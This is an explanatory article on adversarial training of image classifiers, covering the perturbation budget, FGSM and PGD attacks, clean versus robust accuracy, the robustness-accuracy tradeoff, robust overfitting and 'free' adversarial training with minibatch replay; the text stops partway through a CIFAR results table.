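# Adversarial training at a fixed epsilon: the free and fast procedures, and how to read accuracy at several perturbation sizes

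## The perturbation budget, the attacks and the two accuracies

Adversarial training trains an image classifier, nearly always a neural network, to keep its answer when someone has slightly altered the image. During training, an attack algorithm changes each image, within a fixed limit called epsilon (ε), to push the network towards a mistake. The network then learns from the altered image with its correct label. The attack takes most of the computation, so researchers have looked for versions that need less, including "free" and "fast" adversarial training. The attack also causes most of the difficulty in evaluating the trained network, because a weak attack makes a fragile network look robust.

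*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) named the problem that adversarial training addresses. An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose to make a model err, usually by so little that a person would not notice. Szegedy and colleagues altered a set of ordinary photographs so that AlexNet, an early image classifier, labelled every one of them an ostrich. Their comparison with random noise shows that the harm depends far more on the direction of a change than on its size. On handwritten digits, with pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, targeted changes of a typical size of 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right.

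### The limit and its units

A digital image is a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value at each point, 3,072 values in all, and "pixel value" here means any one of them. Write x for the image and δ (delta) for the perturbation, the list of changes added to it. The L-infinity norm of δ, written ‖δ‖∞, is the size of the largest change in the list. The usual limit is

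‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

which means, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, explain, that the attacker cannot change any individual pixel by more than ε. Nothing limits how many pixels change. All 3,072 values may move by the full ε at once, and in practice most attacks do roughly that.

Papers give ε in different units, which causes needless confusion. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and papers that use this scale write ε = 8. Others divide the values by 255, so that pixels run from 0 to 1 and the same limit becomes 8/255, or about 0.031. Some networks rescale the pixels again. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) fooled a network with ε = 0.007. That would be nearly two pixel units on the 0-to-1 scale, but it was only one because the network's conversion had stretched the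 scale.

Four collections of labelled images recur in this literature. The figures for the two CIFAR sets come from Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*.

- MNIST holds handwritten digits in ten classes, as greyscale images of 784 pixels.
- CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.
- CIFAR-100 has the same format and the same total, spread over a hundred classes, which leaves 500 training images per class where CIFAR-10 has 5,000.
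- ImageNet holds larger photographs in many more classes, fine enough to separate breeds of sled dog, and researchers usually test on its 50,000 validation images.

The usual ε depends on the dataset. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust classifiers, fixed it at 8/255 for both CIFAR sets and 4/255 for ImageNet. MNIST papers use 0.3 on the 0–1 scale, which is about 76 pixel units and nearly ten times the CIFAR figure. MNIST allows a larger ε because its images are almost pure black and white, and Goodfellow and colleagues point out that people still read the digits without trouble after changes of this order. Once ε exceeds 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey square, so no classifier could tell them apart.

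A limit of this kind is a crude model of what a real attacker can do. Carlini and colleagues call it highly limited. Rotating a picture slightly, for instance, can change thousands of pixels by more than the limit without confusing a human viewer. They defend the model because a network that fails under this limit will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. Passing the test is therefore necessary for broader robustness but far from sufficient.

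### Loss, gradient and the two passes

A classifier takes an image and outputs a probability for each class. The loss is a single number that measures how bad this output is, given the true label. A common choice is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gave to the true class. At p = 0.9 the loss is about 0.1, and at p = 0.1 it is about 2.3.

A forward pass through the network's layers computes the output and the loss from an image. A backward pass then works from the loss back through the same layers to compute the gradient, which gives, for each quantity of interest, how fast the loss would rise if that quantity increased slightly. In ordinary training these quantities are the weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and the training program moves each weight slightly against its gradient to reduce the loss. Each update uses a small batch of images,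 called a minibatch, and an epoch is one run through the whole training set. With minibatches of 128 images, an epoch on CIFAR-10 takes 391 updates.

An attack uses backpropagation, as training does, but it keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels to increase the loss. The backward pass computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value. This requires full knowledge of the network. Carlini and colleagues argue that an evaluation should give the attacker that knowledge, following the principle from cryptography that a defence must not depend on keeping its design secret.

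### The fast gradient sign method

Let g be the gradient of the loss L with respect to the image, with one entry gᵢ for each of the n pixel values. For a small perturbation the loss is roughly linear:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The attacker wants the sum on the right to be as large as possible, while every δᵢ stays between −ε and ε. The L-infinity limit makes this easy, because it applies to each pixel value separately and the terms do not compete for a shared allowance. The best choice for a positive gᵢ is δᵢ = ε, and for a negative gᵢ it is δᵢ = −ε. Either way the term contributes ε|gᵢ|. The best permitted perturbation is therefore

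δ = ε · sign(g)

and it raises the linear approximation of the loss by ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|). This is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM for short, which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014. It costs one forward and one backward pass.

Take an image of three pixels with g = (0.02, −0.05, 0.01) and ε = 8, counting pixels from 0 to 255. The perturbation is (8, −8, 8), and the loss rises by 0.16 + 0.40 + 0.08 = 0.64. Had the attacker brightened all three pixels by 8 instead, the rise would have been 0.16 − 0.40 + 0.08 = −0.16, so a change of exactly the same size would have helped the classifier. (On the 0–1 scale each gradient is 255 times larger and ε is 255 times smaller, and the answer is still 0.64.)

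The sum grows with the number of pixels, and real images have far more than three. Suppose the average absolute gradient over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image is only 0.0001. At ε = 8, the linear estimate of the rise in loss is about 2.5, enough to take the probability of the true class from 90% to under 8%. Random noise does not add up like this, because its positive and negative contributions largely cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues thought that adversarial examples exist mainly because networks behave too linearly, which lets many tiny effects add up in the same direction.

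For some simple models, no permitted perturbation can raise the loss more than FGSM's sign step. Logistic regression is one example, because its loss depends only on a single weighted sum of the pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM at ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

For deep networks, the formula above is only an approximation, and sometimes a poor one. Many of these networks are piecewise linear, and the formula holds only within one piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the straight path between an image and its FGSM version crosses many pieces, and tends to cross more than a path in a random direction does. FGSM still fools undefended networks very often, so the linear account has some use for constructing attacks, but it is weaker as an explanation of why they work. An attacker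 who wants the most damaging perturbation also has good reason to recompute the gradient after moving a little.

### Projected gradient descent

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, did just that. Their method takes a small sign step, computes a fresh gradient at the new image, steps again, and after each step clips the result back into the permitted range:

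next x = Clip( current x + α · sign(gradient at current x) )

The step size α (alpha) sets how far the attack moves each pixel in one step, while ε limits how far the pixel may end up from its original value. Clipping keeps each pixel within ε of its original value and within the ordinary range of pixel values. At ε = 8, a pixel that starts at 100 must stay between 92 and 108, and a pixel that starts at 3 must stay between 0 and 11.

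*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made a version of this the standard under the name projected gradient descent, or PGD. "Projected" refers to the clipping, and "descent" is used because climbing the loss, as the attack does, is the same as descending its negative. Their version begins at a random point inside the permitted range instead of at the original image. PGD-k means PGD with k steps, as in *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019), and each step needs a full forward and backward pass. Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 at ε = 8 on CIFAR-10, and with forty steps of size 0.01 at ε = 0.3 on MNIST.

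In the CIFAR-10 attack, a pixel value that is 100 in the original image might be 97 after the random start. If its gradient stays positive, the value rises to 99, 101, 103, 105 and 107, then stops at the limit of 108. If the gradient changes sign on the way, the value moves back down. FGSM can't reverse direction like this because it takes only one step.

PGD can end at different points depending on where it starts, because the loss surface has many separate peaks. A restart runs the whole attack again from another random point, and the image counts as broken if any run succeeds. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They took this as a sign that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they granted that isolated higher peaks could exist. Some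 caution seems warranted, because runs that reach similar losses can still differ in whether the network misclassifies the image. On MNIST, their network's accuracy fell from 93.2% with one run of PGD-40 to 90.4% with twenty.

### Clean, attacked and true robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Attacked accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a named attack at a stated ε. A model can have high clean accuracy and still misclassify every attacked image. In the CIFAR-100 experiments of Shafahi and colleagues, an ordinarily trained network had a clean accuracy of 78.84% and an attacked accuracy of 0.00% under PGD-20. After adversarial training with PGD-7, the same architecture had accuracies of 59.87% and 22.76%, respectively.

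Accuracy under attack means little unless the attack is named. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. At ε = 8, the same network scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20.

The quantity of interest is true robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation. An attack tries only some of these perturbations, so accuracy under attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. A stronger attack lowers the bound, but nobody can tell from the attack alone how far the bound still is from the true value. Testing every perturbation is infeasible. Even in whole pixel units, ε = 8 leaves up to 17 options for each of an image's 3,072 values, and the number of combinations has about 3,780 digits. Croce and colleagues note that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for single-layer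 networks, so no efficient general method is known.

For very small networks, robust accuracy can sometimes be computed exactly. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, trained a small MNIST network with PGD and attacked it at ε = 0.1 with fifty steps of PGD and ten restarts. Its accuracy under this attack was 97.66%. Exact verification, which determines for each image whether any harmful perturbation exists, gave 96.7%, so PGD missed a successful perturbation on about one image in a hundred. The small gap is reassuring, but the network was tiny and the task easy, and the same calculation at ε = 0.3 was already too large to finish. For bigger networks the gap is unknown, and it can be wide under gradient masking, where harmful perturbations exist but the gradients do not lead the attack to them. To get a tighter and more comparable upper bound, many researchers now report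 accuracy under AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks from *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020).

Wong and colleagues trained that MNIST network at ε = 0.3 and verified it at 0.1, so one experiment can involve two epsilons. The training epsilon limits the attack during training and is fixed once the model is trained. The test epsilon limits the attack on the finished model and can take any value the tester chooses. Plotting attacked accuracy against the test epsilon gives the model's accuracy curve. Papers often use the same value for both and write a single ε, which only causes problems when someone compares models with different training epsilons. The step size α is a separate setting that may also differ between training and testing.

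### The training objective

Mądry and colleagues put the aim of adversarial training into one expression. With θ (theta) for the weights and y for the true label of image x, it is

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The goal is to find the weights that minimize the average loss after each image has undergone the permitted change that makes the loss largest for those same weights. This is called a "min-max" problem because the attacker solves the inner maximization and the trainer solves the outer minimization.

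This formula is appealing because it covers every attack within the limit. If the inner maximum is close to zero for an image, no permitted perturbation can make the network misclassify it, whatever method the attacker uses. In practice the guarantee is weaker. Training minimises the average over the training images, and the network may do worse on new ones. More seriously, nobody can compute the inner maximum for a deep network, so training approximates it with FGSM or PGD, and the network learns to resist the perturbations that these attacks happen to find.

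The inner maximum also depends on θ. The worst perturbation for the old weights may not be the worst for the new ones, so the attack has to start over after every update, and an epoch has hundreds of updates.

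## Multi-step adversarial training at a fixed budget

Mądry and colleagues deal with this by running a new PGD attack on every minibatch before each weight update. One training iteration on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 goes as follows.

1. Take a minibatch of images with their correct labels.
2. Add a random number between −8 and 8 to each pixel value.
3. With the weights held fixed, take the seven clipped sign steps of PGD-7, at one forward and one backward pass per step.
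4. Run one more forward and backward pass on the altered images, this time to get the gradient for the weights, and update the weights once.

Training then discards the perturbations. When the same image appears in the next epoch, the attack starts from a new random point, which is why Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarting PGD several times within one iteration. Seven steps of size 2 can move a pixel value by at most 14, but the permitted range is 16 wide, so a value that starts near one edge can't reach the other. The test attack's twenty steps are enough to cross the full range.

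Step 4 treats the perturbation as fixed, although the attacker's best choice changes with the weights. For smooth functions this does no harm, because by Danskin's theorem a weight update that reduces the loss at the worst perturbation also reduces the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions do not hold here, because these networks are not differentiable everywhere and PGD finds the maximum only approximately. Mądry and colleagues rely instead on the observation that the loss on attacked training images fell steadily during training.

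### What the attack costs

Adversarial training with k attack steps takes k + 1 forward-backward passes per iteration, while ordinary training takes one. PGD-7 therefore takes eight, or 3,128 passes per epoch on CIFAR-10 instead of 391. The measured slowdown is a little smaller, at 6.9 times. Shafahi and colleagues list 780 minutes for ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and 5,418 minutes, nearly four days, for PGD-7.

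Their CIFAR-100 runs suggest an explanation for the missing pass. Ordinary training took 811 minutes, PGD-2 took 2,053 and PGD-7 took 5,157, so the five extra steps between PGD-2 and PGD-7 added about 621 minutes each. Subtracting two such steps from the PGD-2 time leaves 811 minutes, the same as ordinary training. The k + 1 rule therefore gives the right number of passes, but an attack step takes only about 77% as long as an ordinary iteration (about 85% on CIFAR-10). A likely reason is that an attack step loads no new images and updates no weights. Either way, training time grows linearly with k.

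In 2017 this method reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255. The same architecture reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training, about eight points higher. Mądry and colleagues called the result "still far from satisfactory", and later reruns of the same method do better.

### What the training epsilon decides

The training objective uses a single constant ε, so every image gets the same limit, whether it shows a clear ship or a blurred bird. When ε is 8, a perturbation that changes even one pixel value by 9 never enters the loss, so training does not directly constrain how the network responds to it. On MNIST, the network that Mądry and colleagues trained at 0.3 remained robust at smaller test epsilons, but its accuracy dropped sharply soon after 0.3.

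Training with a larger epsilon lowers clean accuracy. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained the same CIFAR-10 architecture at several values of epsilon and attacked each model at the value used to train it.

| Training and test ε | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Attacked accuracy after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.20% | – | – |
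| 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% | 0.99% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% | 0.08% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% | 0.00% |

The rows can be compared directly on clean accuracy but not on accuracy under attack, because the test gets harder with each row. The fall from 70% to 42% under attack therefore does not mean that training at 8/255 made the network more fragile. Adversarial training reduces clean accuracy much less on MNIST, where it was 99.31% after ordinary training, 99.36% after adversarial training at ε = 0.1 and 97.37% at ε = 0.3. Mixing unaltered images into each minibatch doesn't remove the tradeoff. With half of each batch unaltered, the CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 gained about five points of clean accuracy and lost about four under attack.

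Measuring how the training epsilon affects robustness requires a fixed test epsilon. *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness* (Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues, 2019) fixed it at 0.3 for MNIST and at 0.03 for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The study varied the training epsilon and the share of each minibatch replaced with attacked images, testing 50 combinations per dataset with ten runs each. Clean accuracy tended to fall as either setting grew. Accuracy on attacked images rose at first, but it also fell steeply when both settings were large. On MNIST, this fall began at a training epsilon of 0.3 when every training image was attacked.

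Duesterwald and colleagues attribute the collapse to networks too small for the task. Mądry and colleagues had seen an extreme version, in which their smallest networks, trained with PGD, predicted the same class for every image, although ordinary training of the same networks worked. A network that ignores its input and gives each of ten classes a probability of 10% has a loss of about 2.3 on every image, and no attack can raise it. If a small network can't get its average loss under attack below 2.3, ignoring the image is the better solution under the training objective. A wider network can have enough capacity to avoid this. Duesterwald and colleagues note that another group trained one on SVHN at a limit of 0.047 on attacked images only, a setting at which their own network failed.

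The best training epsilon can also differ from the test epsilon. The most robust MNIST setting in the grid search used a training epsilon of 0.49, well above the test epsilon of 0.3, with 86% of each batch attacked. It reached 93.4% accuracy under attack and 97.4% on clean images. On SVHN, the most robust setting reached 40.0% under attack and 70.9% clean, while another reached 38.3% and 85.6%. The most robust setting therefore gained 1.7 points of attacked accuracy but lost almost fifteen points of clean accuracy, a trade-off that a single accuracy figure for that setting would not show.

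### The argument that robustness must cost accuracy

Tsipras and colleagues thought that the loss of clean accuracy might be unavoidable, no matter how good the training method is or how much data it has. They constructed a classification task where they could prove this. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input has one strong feature, which equals y with probability p (here 0.95) and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η (eta) is small. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only about 51% of the time.

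The argument then runs:

1. Together, the weak features predict the label almost perfectly. Their average has mean 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right about 99.9% of the time.
2. An attacker with ε = 2η = 0.06 can subtract 0.06y from every weak feature. Their means become −0.03y, which is exactly the distribution of the opposite class, and the average is now wrong about 99.9% of the time.
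3. The same attacker can't flip the strong feature, which sits at +1 or −1. A classifier that uses only this feature scores 95% with or without the attack.
4. Any classifier that beats 95% on clean inputs has to use the weak features to correct the strong one when it is wrong, and the attacker can exploit exactly that.

If clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, the theorem limits attacked accuracy to δ · p/(1 − p), which is 19δ for p = 0.95. Here δ is an error rate, not a perturbation. At this p, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

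The 19% limit comes from inputs whose strong feature indicates +1 and whose weak features indicate −1. Such an input could be an unaltered −1 input from the 5% with a wrong strong feature, or an attacked +1 input from the other 95%, and the classifier cannot distinguish the two. To reach 99% clean accuracy, it can predict +1 for at most a fifth of the unaltered inputs of this kind. It therefore classifies at most a fifth of the attacked ones correctly, and a fifth of 95% is 19%. More data would not help, because the limit comes from the distribution itself.

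This argument is sound, but it applies to photographs only if ordinary classifiers get their last few points of accuracy from many weak features, and if no more robust features could replace them. Tsipras and colleagues support the first condition by showing that a linear classifier distinguishing handwritten 5s from 7s gives weight even to pixels barely correlated with the label, and that adversarial training removes this weight. They have less evidence for the second. People seem to be both accurate and robust, which counts against it, but the researchers reply that people do worse than machines on some benchmarks, perhaps because people ignore these weak features.

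### Replies from separation and from finite data

The classes in the constructed task overlap, since the same input can carry either label. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether classes of real images also overlap. They measured the L-infinity distance from each training image to the closest one with a different label. On CIFAR-10 the smallest distance was 0.212, or 54 pixel units. At ε = 8, two images can be perturbed into the same image only if they are within 16 units of each other. Test images were at least 0.220 from any training image of another class. Margins were similarly wide on MNIST and a reduced ImageNet, and narrower on SVHN, after they removed a few duplicate or very noisy examples from the reduced ImageNet and SVHN.

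If classes are at least 2r apart, a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists. Yang and colleagues give one that computes the distance from the input to the nearest possible image of each class and picks the closest class. It is robust because an image that has moved by less than r is still closer to its own class than to any other.

This shows that these datasets lack the overlap in the constructed task, at least among the images collected. It doesn't provide a usable classifier, because the rule requires the set of all possible cats, not just 5,000 of them. The distance is also a weak test of how alike two pictures look, because changing a single pixel value by 54 is enough to put two images 54 apart, and two photographs of the same cat could easily differ by that much. Yang and colleagues accept that the remaining problem is one of learning. The robust training methods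 they tested had large gaps between training and test accuracy, and adding dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, narrowed the gaps for two of them.

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, explain how a shortage of data can reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs even when a perfect classifier exists. Their example is a linear rule with three weights. The true weights are (1, 0, w) and the only training input is (0, 0, 1). Training picks the smallest weights that fit, which are (0, 0, w), so the first weight is off by 1 and the second is right. A correctly labelled extra input, (1, 1, 0), then plays the role of the perturbed image. With it, the first two weights must sum to 1, and the smallest such pair is 0.5 and 0.5. This halves the error in the first weight but puts the second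 off by 0.5. If the second input feature has more than three times the variance of the first in the population, the error on ordinary inputs goes up.

In this account, the damage should shrink as data accumulates, and Raghunathan and colleagues did find that the clean-accuracy gap between adversarial and ordinary training on CIFAR-10 narrowed with more labelled images. But Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could help clean accuracy when images were few, most clearly on MNIST, and began to hurt it as the training set grew. The two trends may apply to different ranges of data or different datasets, but neither shows what happens with unlimited data.

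The practical evidence favours the data explanation. Raghunathan and colleagues used an ordinary classifier to label a large pool of unlabelled images, then added these images to adversarial training. Clean and attacked accuracy both improved over plain adversarial training at every labelled-set size they tried. This would be surprising if the two goals were simply opposed. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also concludes that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data. A third explanation, that the networks cannot represent a robust solution, is consistent with the collapse of very small networks. Raghunathan and colleagues doubt that this applies to large networks, because they can fit even randomly labelled images perfectly.

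So the usual methods do lose clean accuracy when trained on 50,000 images, but the theorem doesn't show that this loss is unavoidable for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

### Images close to another class

Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, blame the use of the same ε for every image. They argue that at common values of ε the permitted regions around images of different classes overlap, so no network can fully satisfy the training objective. In their example, the region around a picture of a bird contains pictures of deer, so a network that labels the whole region "bird" must misclassify those deer.

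As a claim about the images in CIFAR-10, this conflicts with the distances that Yang and colleagues later measured, because differently labelled training images are all much more than 16 units apart. Balaji and colleagues do say that the deer are not in the training set. Their evidence is a set of blurry or ambiguous images that look like another class to a person after a perturbation of 8 or more. That weaker claim is plausible, because some photographs have so little to identify them that a small change could make a person hesitate. For these, the fixed label is a questionable target at ε = 8. A page of selected examples doesn't show how many such images there are.

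Their remedy gives each training image its own limit. Training starts with several warm-up epochs at a uniform ε of 8, because an untrained network fails every attack and would drive all limits towards zero. Then the algorithm attacks each image at 1.9 units above its current limit. If the network still answers correctly, this larger value becomes the target. If not, the algorithm attacks at the current limit, which becomes the target if the network answers correctly. Otherwise, the target is 1.9 units below the current limit. The limit then moves a tenth of the way to the target, so an image at 8 can go to 8.19 or 7.81 in one epoch. Images that the network misclassifies even without an attack go into the weight update unaltered.

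The average limit settled near 11. A uniform limit of 8 was apparently too small for many images, though others ended up with limits below 8. The table compares adaptive and fixed-limit training under a 1,000-step PGD attack, with ε = 8 on the CIFAR sets.

| Dataset and network | Clean, fixed ε | Clean, adaptive | Attacked, fixed ε | Attacked, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 83.20% | 87.26% | 42.36% | 41.16% |
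| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-32-10 | 86.85% | 91.34% | 44.84% | 46.54% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 55.11% | 63.90% | 19.91% | 17.11% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-32-10 | 59.58% | 68.80% | 25.49% | 24.36% |

Adaptive training raises clean accuracy by four to nine points, and where it lowers accuracy under attack, the loss is one to three points. (Another table in the same paper gives the wide CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy as 90.67% instead of 91.34%.) Lowering a uniform ε would also raise clean accuracy, so a fair comparison has to cover the whole range of fixed limits from 1 to 8. Balaji and colleagues made that comparison, and adaptive training gave a better trade-off between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. But when the attacker computed perturbations on a separately trained copy, the adaptively trained wide CIFAR-10 network was 58.20% accurate, against 62.77% for the one trained with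 a fixed limit.

On ImageNet, adaptive training improved accuracy on clean images and at smaller perturbations but reduced it at larger ones. The fixed limit was ε = 16, and the attack pushed each image towards a randomly chosen wrong class, which is easier to resist than an attack that accepts any error. With a ResNet-50, adaptive training raised clean accuracy from 50.99% to 62.71% and attacked accuracy at ε = 8 from 49.11% to 54.63%. Attacked accuracy fell from 44.71% to 39.90% at ε = 12 and from 35.82% to 22.72% at ε = 16, so the fixed limit is the better choice when the largest perturbations matter most.

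None of this confirms the overlap explanation. If robust classifiers are limited by too little data, easing the robustness requirement on the hardest images should also help clean accuracy, whether or not those images resemble another class. Training on unaltered copies of misclassified images may also account for some of the gain. The method adds computation to an already demanding procedure, since choosing a limit can take two further PGD attacks per image. The ResNet-50 run used 64 GPUs for 92 hours.

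### Robustness lost late in training

Ordinary image classifiers usually tolerate long training well, but adversarially trained ones become less robust to attacks on new images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and measured accuracy on test images attacked with PGD-10 at 8/255 throughout training. Accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after epoch 100, when the schedule first cut the learning rate (the size of the weight updates). It then dropped to 48.6% by the end of training, even though the loss on attacked training images kept falling.

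Rice and colleagues call this gradual decline robust overfitting. It is separate from the sudden collapse that can occur in single-step training. They found it on every dataset they tried. Robust accuracy fell from 28.1% to 21.4% on CIFAR-100, and from 37.3% to an average of 14.5% on ImageNet at 4/255, where the last epochs fluctuated widely. Larger networks reached higher peaks but still declined afterwards. Smoother learning-rate schedules lowered the peak and made the decline smoother without preventing it. By the end of training, penalties on large weights and two common forms of image augmentation did no better than early stopping. Only a large set of extra images, labelled by an ordinary classifier, clearly improved on early stopping, and only when combined with it, which again suggests a shortage of data.

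The remedy is to save checkpoints of the weights at intervals and keep the best one. The training loss can't identify the best checkpoint, because it keeps improving while robustness declines. Clean accuracy doesn't measure robustness, and choosing by attacked accuracy on the test images would mean selecting the model with the same data used to evaluate it. Rice and colleagues therefore set aside 1,000 of the training images, attacked these during training, and kept the checkpoint that did best on them. With a ResNet-18 this gave 53.1% attacked accuracy on the test set, against 53.3% for the best checkpoint in hindsight. An accuracy near 50% measured on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.6 points, which is small enough to detect a decline of eight points but too large to rank neighbouring checkpoints reliably. Later recipes often add weight averaging, which makes the final model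 depend less on any single checkpoint.

The choice of checkpoint can decide which method looks better. TRADES, a 2019 training method that balances clean error against error under attack, had a reported accuracy of 56.6% under PGD-20, apparently a large advance on plain PGD training. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end of its schedule, its accuracy dropped to 49.4%. Plain PGD training with the same architecture and test attack reached 57.7% at its best checkpoint, although they chose that checkpoint using the test set.

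## Free adversarial training by replaying each minibatch

PGD-7 training runs eight forward and backward passes for every weight update, seven of them only to build the attack. Shafahi and colleagues noticed that the eighth pass already does nearly all the computation needed for another attack step. To find the gradient for the weights, a backward pass also computes how the loss depends on each layer's input. The first layer's input is the image, so continuing the calculation through that layer gives the gradient for the pixels with almost no extra computation.

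One shared pass can therefore update the weights and move the perturbation by one sign step, but PGD-7 takes seven. To take more steps, Shafahi and colleagues train on the same minibatch m times in a row, which they call minibatch replay. Each image then receives m attack steps, each with a weight update, before training moves to the next minibatch.

### The algorithm

1. Set every value of the perturbation δ to 0. This happens only once, at the start of the whole training run.
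2. Take a minibatch of images x with their labels.
3. Run one forward and backward pass on x + δ, and keep both the gradient for the weights and the gradient for the images.
4. Move the weights against their gradient, as in ordinary training.
5. Add ε · sign(image gradient) to δ.
6. Clip every value of δ to the range from −ε to ε.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 until the minibatch has had m passes.
8. Go on to the next minibatch without resetting δ.

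Free adversarial training divides the planned number of epochs by m, the number of times it replays each minibatch, so the total number of weight updates stays the same as in ordinary training.

The attack step has the full size ε, whereas Mądry and colleagues used a step of 2 at ε = 8. Because δ starts at 0 and moves by ε each time, every value in it is −ε, 0 or ε. The image gradient in step 5 comes from the weights before step 4, so the new perturbation is applied to a network that has already changed a little.

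This example uses ε = 8, m = 2 and three pixel values from one image, (100, 60, 200). The previous minibatch left the perturbation (8, −8, 0) at this image's position in the batch. The gradient signs are made up.

| Pass | δ at the start | What the network sees | Gradient signs | δ after the step and clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First replay | (8, −8, 0) | (108, 52, 200) | (−, −, +) | (0, −8, 8) |
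| Second replay | (0, −8, 8) | (100, 52, 208) | (+, +, +) | (8, 0, 8) |

In the first replay, the second value would go to −16, and clipping returns it to −8. The weights change after each row, so the two attack steps use gradients from slightly different networks. The minibatch ends after the second replay, so the network never trains on this image with the perturbation (8, 0, 8). That perturbation is instead added to the image in the same position in the next minibatch. If that image has the values (30, 150, 90), the network first trains on it as (38, 150, 98).

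The first of the m weight updates on each minibatch uses a perturbation made for other images, while the remaining m − 1 use steps computed for the current images. These first updates make up half of all updates at m = 2 and one in eight at m = 8.

### In what sense it is free

For the CIFAR-10 run at m = 8, Wong and colleagues list 205 epochs. This figure counts every replay as if it were a new pass over the data, and 205 divided by 8 is about 26 actual passes. The same number of weight updates with PGD-7 is far more work:

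| Per training image, over the whole run | Free, m = 8 | PGD-7 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate visits | about 26 | 205 |
| Weight updates | 205 | 205 |
| Attack steps | 205 | 1,435 |
| Forward-backward passes | 205 | 1,640 |

The attack is free in the sense that it adds almost no time to an ordinary training run with the same number of weight updates. On CIFAR-10, Shafahi and colleagues measured 785 minutes for free training at m = 8 and 780 minutes for ordinary training. But 785 minutes is about thirteen hours, and ordinary training can be done on much shorter schedules.

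The method's drawback is mainly that it makes training less varied. The network sees each image on 26 separate occasions instead of 205, and it makes eight updates in a row on the same 128 images, during which it may lose some of what it learned from others. To measure the effect of replay alone, Shafahi and colleagues trained ordinary networks with replay and no attack. Clean accuracy fell slightly at small m and drastically at large m. Even at m = 16, it was above the 87.25% and 59.87% that PGD-7 training reaches on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so moderate replay reduces clean accuracy less than adversarial training does.

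The attack also becomes less precise, because free training updates the weights after every attack step, which changes the loss surface the attack is climbing. PGD holds the weights fixed throughout the attack. The effect is presumably smaller at low learning rates, since small weight updates barely change the surface.

Sharing a pass also causes a problem with batch normalisation layers, which many image classifiers contain. These layers rescale their inputs with averages over the current minibatch during training and with stored averages during testing. Attacks normally run the network in testing mode and weight updates need training mode, but a shared pass can use only one. Mei, Han and colleagues (2022) recycled gradients in this way in *Fast AdvProp*, though their aim was to improve accuracy on ordinary photographs. Their training broke down when they combined the shared pass with stored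 averages. Minibatch averages fixed that but let information about the labels leak between images in the same minibatch, so they had to shuffle the images to prevent it.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Shafahi and colleagues trained a wide residual network (WideResNet-32-10) at ε = 8 with several values of m.

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 PGD-20 | Minutes | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 PGD-20 | Minutes |
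|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 | 78.84% | 0.00% | 811 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.45% | 33.92% | 816 | 69.20% | 15.37% | 816 |
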